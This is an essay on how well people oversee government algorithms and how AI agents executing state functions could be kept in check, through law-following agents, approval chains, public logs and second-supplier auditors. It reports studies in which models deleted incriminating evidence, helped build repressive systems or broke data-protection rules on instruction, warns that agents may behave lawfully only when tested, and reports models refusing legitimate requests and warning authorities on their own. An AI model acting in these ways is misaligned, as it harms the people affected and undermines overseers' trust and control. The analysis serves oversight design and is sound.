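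Spain's VioGén system helps police assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks a woman a series of questions, and the software scores her risk of further abuse from none to extreme. The score largely determines the protection she gets, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officials said police accept the scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted *New York Times* investigation.

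The 95% figure may be old. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that began in 2021, gives the same number, so both could be repeating one measurement. Officers were less likely to raise a score when they felt overworked, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. That makes sense, since a higher score means the police have to do more protection work and think more about the case.

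A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. The review doesn't show how many of those scores a careful officer would have changed. If most women get low scores, many of the deaths will be in that group even if the scores are useful. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so the acceptance figure describes the earlier system.

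### The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County

Reviewers did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a statistical model has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. For cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

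A technical fault then gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so the workers saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) tested whether the workers would notice by recalculating the scores with corrected data and comparing them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, so they overrode the label about a third of the time. When the label was an error, they investigated 57%. They were better at detecting scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They were probably right to do so, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the ones with scores that were too low,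 and for only 15% of the others.

The workers still investigated most of the families that the software had wrongly labelled. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, because the workers had to consider more than risk.

It probably helped that the workers had information from the call itself, could look up records that still held the correct history, and had time to read them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. A benefits agency that automates its claims and keeps a few experienced caseworkers as reviewers may therefore get sound reviews only until those caseworkers retire.

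A high override rate isn't good in itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

### Whom reviewers are willing to overrule

Experiments also suggest that people don't defer to a prediction just because a computer made it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In another experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again regardless of the prediction's source.

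Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later tested Dutch civil servants and did not find this bias. But they ran the test soon after the Dutch benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination, so it is unclear whether civil servants would show the bias at other times.

Police officers were similarly selective. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers can correct a bad recommendation, but may also reject a good one that conflicts with a prejudice.

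If officials mainly overrule results that already seem wrong to them, review gives the least protection to people they distrust. A minister who used a benefits system against an unpopular minority might face fewer overrides than one who used it against a random town.

### Reviewing the work of newer AI

The systems in the Polish, Spanish and Allegheny studies produced a score or a category. A language model can also summarize the file, recommend a decision and write a persuasive justification. The override rates from those studies are therefore at best a rough guide to how often officials will override a language model.

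*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which AI tools that gave people direct answers, instead of helping them think a question through, made them rely on the tools more over time. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, these people were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article is a short commentary that gives no error rates, so it's hard to judge how large the effect would be in a government office. But an agency that tested its reviewers only in the first week could easily miss a problem that develops over months.

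A Stanford analysis cited by Spatola found that explanations reduce over-reliance only in some conditions, such as when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. Checking an explanation that points to the line in a bank statement behind a refusal would be easier than assessing the claim unaided, but checking three fluent paragraphs about the claimant's circumstances probably wouldn't be.

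### When an agent acts before anyone looks

A reviewer of a single score has one result to judge, but an AI agent settling a claim like the taxi driver's might take 20 steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of claims will contain at least one mistake.

If a person had to approve every step, 1,000 claims would produce 20,000 approval requests, and the reviewer with six hours would have about one second for each. Approving only two important steps per claim, such as a refusal or a payment, would allow about 11 seconds for each. But before the reviewer sees either step, the agent may have misread a bank statement at the third step and based every later step on the error. The final decision would look consistent with the rest of the file because the agent wrote much of it. Some steps are also hard to undo. If the agent has already asked the landlord about the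 cash rent, the landlord will still know about the inquiry after the claim is corrected.

Most government offices aren't set up to monitor software while it runs. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility examined a digital project when something about it changed, such as its data or stage of development. They generally didn't keep overseeing the project after approving it.

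These units could veto projects, and some officials said they cut back their plans before submitting them. But reviewing plans doesn't catch the mistakes an agent makes that nobody planned. Schmitz and colleagues argue that approval by a separate unit can't keep up with the number of things an agent does. They want the departments that use agents to supervise them continuously. They also want some central oversight, because staff who work with an agent every day may let it influence their judgement.

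This seems right about where supervision has to happen, but the people who would do it are already busy. The interviewed officials described heavy workloads and limited digital skills outside the specialist units, and said staff tended to see overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. All six had taken the same course on AI in government, so they may know more about the subject than most officials. The study didn't measure how many agent errors anyone caught.

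### Rules that make a flawed system acceptable

In 2022 Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can do harm. A government can use the overseer to justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing its problems. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the overseer.

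Green proposes instead that an agency justify its use of an algorithm beforehand. It would have to show why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its reviewers can oversee the algorithm. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

The Allegheny results count against any general claim that people can't oversee an algorithm. But they fit Green's proposal fairly well, because it would require agencies to produce this kind of evidence. Few agencies could do so. The EDPS makes the milder recommendation that an agency treat a system as if it decided alone when staff rely heavily on its advice. An agency could do this without a new law, but it would have to admit how rarely its staff disagree with the software.

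Green's argument also applies to deliberate abuse. A minister who had quietly changed the rules for northern claims could truthfully say that a trained official had approved every refusal, which would make the refusals look more legitimate than if the software had issued them alone.

### Noticing that the whole function has changed

A reviewer normally checks a result against the rules, so if someone has changed the rules, the result passes. The Allegheny workers corrected many individual scores, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the underlying fault if the screen had also shown the model's inputs, which implies that they hadn't found it. They could tell that a particular family's score looked wrong without realizing that the database was returning zeros for many other families.

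Poland's profiling of unemployed people offers a closer parallel to a change made from above. Under the law, a person's profile should ensure help appropriate to that person's needs. The labour ministry instead adjusted the formula to put about 60% of unemployed people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the other two. In 2015 it quietly changed the targets to 70% in the middle profile and 15% in each of the others. The ministry estimated that this would affect more than a tenth of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands.

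The aim was apparently to ration a small budget, not to seize control of the state. But a few people at the ministry changed what a national service did while caseworkers in every job centre went on reviewing the formula's proposals one at a time. Staff from eight job centres had helped to design the questionnaire, so some officials knew more than others. Outsiders learned how the formula worked after a watchdog organization won access to it in court, and researchers learned about the targets from internal documents the ministry later gave them. Case-by-case review seems to have played no part in either discovery.

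Each reviewer may see too few cases to spot a change, like a police officer who sees only their own tasks. Suppose ten reviewers each see ten northern housing claims a day, mixed in with many others, and the software normally refuses one in ten. Someone adds the demand for further proof of residence, and refusals rise to three in ten. Each reviewer now sees about three northern refusals a day instead of one, but even before the change, they would have seen three or more by chance on about one day in 14. A clerk who counted all 100 northern claims would find about 30 refusals instead of ten, which would almost never happen by chance.

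These cases are weak evidence because nobody designed them to test whether reviewers notice when a government function has been redirected. An agency could test this by adding an improper rule to a copy of its system and giving its reviewers the results. This would tell the agency more than planting single mistakes would, since reviewers could be good at catching those and still miss the rule.

People quickly noticed problems with the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set school grades in 2020. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help, Ofqual demanded non-disclosure agreements. Students, parents and teachers forced the government to abandon the grades within days. The students all received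 their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, whereas housing claimants in the north would get their letters on different days and have no prediction to compare them with.

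## Ways to keep control divided when AI executes

People who review single cases rarely seem to notice when someone has redirected the whole system, so a government that automates execution needs other ways to stop a few people from redirecting it. It could use AI agents that refuse illegal orders, require more people to approve software changes, or make those changes easier for outsiders to detect. Researchers have tested whether AI models refuse such orders, but most of the other safeguards are still proposals, at least for AI agents.

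### AI henchmen and law-following agents

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents in sensitive government work to be law-following. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps their principal. An effective henchman would still obey many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only to keep its principal out of trouble.

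O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, there may be nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and the state may be immune. Since lawsuits would deter so little, they want the agent to refuse to do it.

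In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that Congress fund an agency's AI agents only after the agency has shown, using a specified test, that they follow the law. Their main concern is AI used in surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and prisons. An agent that designs leaflets for national parks could probably do without the test.

Requiring agents to obey every law would probably make them unworkable, so the proposal focuses on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. That might not protect the northern housing claimants, because asking applicants for proof of residence isn't a crime, and lawyers could argue about whether singling out one region is unconstitutional.

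An agent also needs a way to handle disputed law. If it relied on its own reading, it might reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyer shares and apply it to everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. In predicting, the agent would have to ignore some things that can affect the outcome, such as whether a judge takes bribes. Prediction also wouldn't help much with the many rules that bind the executive branch but are unlikely to reach a court.

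Whoever settles these disputes gains influence over every agent at once. If a single district judge could settle them, that judge's unusual legal views would apply across the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending them first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. With three judges, at least two would have to agree, and a president couldn't know in advance whom to pressure.

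### Favourable opinions and changed laws

*Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains that an American president's legal interpretations bind the executive branch, and that presidents usually delegate interpretation to the attorney general, who passes it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Courts don't review most of what the executive branch does, so if AI agents treated the office's opinions as law, a few lawyers could get every agent to accept an illegal order by writing one memo. But agents that ignored the opinions would be overruling an elected president. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress could probably require agents to follow the law without intruding on the president's authority, but they want a stronger constitutional argument first.

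A government with a majority in parliament can also change the law, and law-following agents would then carry out the new law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI (2026)* limits its proposal to rules "developed through legitimate institutions and processes", but somebody has to judge which institutions are still legitimate. Models may already defer too much to rules, since *Blind Refusal (2026)* found that they refuse to help users get around unjust, absurd and illegitimate ones. Still, if a minister had to pass a law instead of having someone edit a file, the opposition and the press would at least hear about it.

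The people who train the agents gain power too. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 40 scholars, who asked whether an agent should interpret a statute by its text or its purpose, and how strictly it should apply rules that legislators never expected anyone to enforce in full. A developer could settle both questions for a whole government. Some participants also worried that giving agents legal duties would distract from the developers' own responsibility.

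Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law may exploit loopholes, while one trained on its spirit has to make the kind of moral judgement that the law was supposed to replace. Hernandez Delgado also sees no technical reason why training an agent to obey the law should be easier than training it to have good values, and warns that agents may learn to behave lawfully only during tests. The last objection seems the most serious, because the proposal depends on testing agents before a government uses them.

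### What models refuse now

Tests from 2026 suggest that refusal depends heavily on which model a government buys and how openly the government states its purpose. In March, *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall) tested five leading models on 138 authoritarian requests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when Hall presented the request as a routine change to software clearly built for repression, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 refused to build a system to identify protest organizers from their faces, yet it fixed a bug in a social-credit database without questioning its purpose.

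The coding result matters more for control of the state, because system-level officials mostly make changes through code and don't need to explain their motives. Newer models may do better.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests in which the user would take power from another party. The refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a society, so the models usually helped even then. They refused more often when the requester claimed to be an AI agent, which could matter if government AI agents pass orders to one another. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and left out illegal methods, so the results are only a rough guide to how a model would treat an unlawful order.

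Other researchers have tested whether AI models obey specific laws. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes ten scenarios in which an ordinary-looking instruction would, in context, break the GDPR or the EU's AI Act. These instructions resemble the minister's sentence about proof of residence. The share of cases in which a model obeyed the law ranged from 14% to 56% across the 18 models. According to *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance*, three AI judges compared each conversation with the legal text.

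Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models work as purchasing assistants under a regulation. The models' compliance rates differed by up to 46 percentage points, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted which would comply. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) found that about 58% of models fully complied with their instructions, and that models of similar size and ability behaved differently. So an agency can't assume that a more capable model will be a better check, and has to test the one it plans to use.

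None of these tests quite matches the case of a minister giving an unlawful order to an agent already working in a government office. An agency may also prefer a model that never refuses. *ARMOR 2025 (2026)*, a benchmark for military use, treats refusal as a failure. No model it lists refused more than 1.7% of the questions, but refusals tended to concern serious matters such as the treatment of detainees. Refusing to answer a question about the rules is different from refusing to break them, but a defence ministry that trained its models to stop refusing questions might also make them less likely to refuse unlawful orders.

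### Approvals, public logs and a second supplier

Requiring separate approvals for changes to an agent's instructions or model is a much stronger check if at least one must come from an institution the minister doesn't control. The US Treasury divides approval of payments between two people, but duplicate payments still got through. It's unclear whether any government requires outside approval for changes to an AI agent's instructions.

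The main danger is that approvers sign without understanding what they approve. An outside lawyer who works 150 hours a month and must review 1,000 changes has nine minutes for each. The agency could send the lawyer only the changes that affect who gets paid, how much or how soon, but then whoever classifies the changes could hide one by misclassifying it.

It would probably help to run each new version on last month's claims and show the approvers what changes. For the sentence about proof of residence, the test would show that nearly every northern applicant gets a letter and nobody else does. An approver could understand that in a minute, even if the sentence looked harmless.

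Browsers such as Chrome and Safari already use public, tamper-evident logs to check the certificates that identify websites. Similar logs could stop an administrator from running AI agents on unrecorded instructions, but only if the agents' software rejected any instructions not in the log and someone other than that administrator controlled the software.

Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious system. An independent registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person, software would check each action against the law then in force, and the responsible person or an authority could revoke the agent's permission to act. They list testing the system in practice as an open question. Whoever ran the registry could presumably stop agents across many agencies, so control of the registry would need to be divided too.

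Using one company's model to decide claims and another's to audit them protects against a fault or hidden loyalty in either. How much protection this adds depends on which models are paired. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested what models did when a fictional chief executive told them to delete incriminating messages. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, while Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. If the models behave similarly as auditors, Claude would add a real check on Nova, and GLM might add none. The agency also shouldn't choose or pay the auditing company, because it could then replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

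### Automatic reports and court orders

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI agents could automatically report abuses to Congress, send committees live updates or comply with subpoenas. They raise these as research questions, and no working example seems to exist. Some models may already be inclined to report crimes. In the test with the chief executive, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities.

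A legislature might soon ignore such reports if there were too many. If agents wrongly reported 0.5% of 30,000 monthly claims, a committee would get 150 false alarms a month. A monthly table of waiting times by region would be easier to read and show the delay in the north. The governing party may control the committee, so the opposition would have to receive the table too.

O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether agents could automatically comply with court orders. Software that can delay thousands of claims overnight could also restart them the morning after a judge rules. But someone has to translate the judgment into instructions for the software. If the losing agency does this alone, it can interpret the order narrowly, so the court would need its own expert to check the new instructions.

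Judges and auditors may also need AI tools to keep up with agencies that use AI. A model could search millions of log entries for a change that affected one region. The executive shouldn't control those tools, because it could weaken them while a court was examining its actions. Courts can also put some of the burden of checking AI output on agencies. Ascher's *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* discusses the Learned Societies ruling, which concerned a federal agency's use of a language model. It argues that a model may be unsuitable for a task if the agency can't practicably tell whether its output is accurate.

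### Human posts that could still be a check

A few people could check whether a function had been redirected if they had information that didn't come from the agents. Suppose caseworkers use the original documents to decide a random 1% of the 30,000 monthly claims, then compare their decisions with the agents'. At the old rate of 60 claims each a month, this would take five caseworkers. About 30 of their 300 claims would come from the north, and the agents would have demanded further proof in all 30. The sample would protect small groups much less. If a rule affected only 50 claimants a month, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including any of them.

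These officials would also need protected tenure. David Lebryk, a US Treasury official, refused to stop foreign-aid payments and was out of his job within about a week. Refusing would be less risky if officials had fixed terms and only a court or a large legislative majority could dismiss them. Such protection may be difficult in the United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask how watchdogs inside the executive branch can stay independent of the president.

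Lastly, the officials would need the power to stop a process for everyone. Greg Pearre oversaw hundreds of Social Security staff but couldn't prevent living immigrants from being added to the death records. The power to restore the last approved instructions would be more useful than an off switch, because claims would still be processed.

### The delayed claims again

Suppose the housing-benefit agency adopts the strongest combination of these safeguards. Two people in the rules office, two in the release team and two at an outside body have to sign every change. The minister can't appoint or dismiss the outside body's members. Agents run only instructions that are in the public log. In an emergency, an administrator can restore an earlier approved version but can't add anything new. Two protected auditors have their own supplier and their own sample of claims. Either auditor can restore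 the previous instructions for 30 days, and a court can extend that period.

The minister again wants the agents to demand proof of residence from northern applicants.

| Step | Who must go along | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Write the sentence | Two people in the rules office | 2 |
| Release it | Two people in the release team | 4 |
| Approve it from outside | Two people at the outside body | 6 |
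| Let the delay continue | Both auditors | 8 |

The minister now needs eight people instead of one administrator. Using a model that follows the law might not raise that number, because the sentence looks lawful. Giving opposition legislators the waiting times doesn't raise it either, since they can publicize the delay but can't stop it.

If each of the eight independently refuses 5% of the time, the chance that somebody blocks the delay is about 34%, compared with 5% for the lone administrator. If the minister fills the four posts inside the agency with loyalists who refuse only 1% of the time, the chance falls to about 22%, nearly all of it due to the four people the minister didn't choose.

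Eight people are also much less likely to leak than the 56 who had to cooperate when caseworkers delayed the files. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, the risk of a leak is about 8% with eight people and 43% with 56. The public log matters more here, because the minister would have to defend the new sentence openly, perhaps as a fraud check. Some of the eight might believe that defence.

The total of eight also depends on the population register having similar protection. If one administrator there can mark every northern address as unverified, the agents may ask for proof under their existing instructions. The minister would then need only three people: that administrator and the two auditors.

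### What the safeguards cost

If each of the three offices takes three working days to approve a change, even an urgent correction takes nine. An old error that causes 300 wrong refusals a month would cause about 130 more during that wait. Restoring an earlier version wouldn't help if that version had the same error.

The money is probably easier to find. Five caseworkers cost little if automation has removed 450 posts. Having a second model check every claim might roughly double the agency's AI bill, though checking a sample would cost less. The outside body would also need lawyers and engineers who could otherwise work on improving the service.

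The most serious drawback is that an elected government becomes less able to act. If each of the eight people wrongly blocks 1% of lawful changes, about eight in every 100 will be blocked by at least one of them. An auditor who disliked a new government's reform could also suspend it for 30 days. O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection to their own proposal may be that it would make it harder for the state to adopt AI quickly. In war, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the lives of soldiers relying on it.

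A government could reduce these drawbacks by reserving the full set of approvals for changes that affect people's money, liberty or votes. It could also require the outside body to publish its reasons for blocking a change within ten days, and let parliament overrule the block in a recorded vote. A government with a majority could then still carry out its programme. It could also delay the north's claims, but its members would have to vote for the delay in public.
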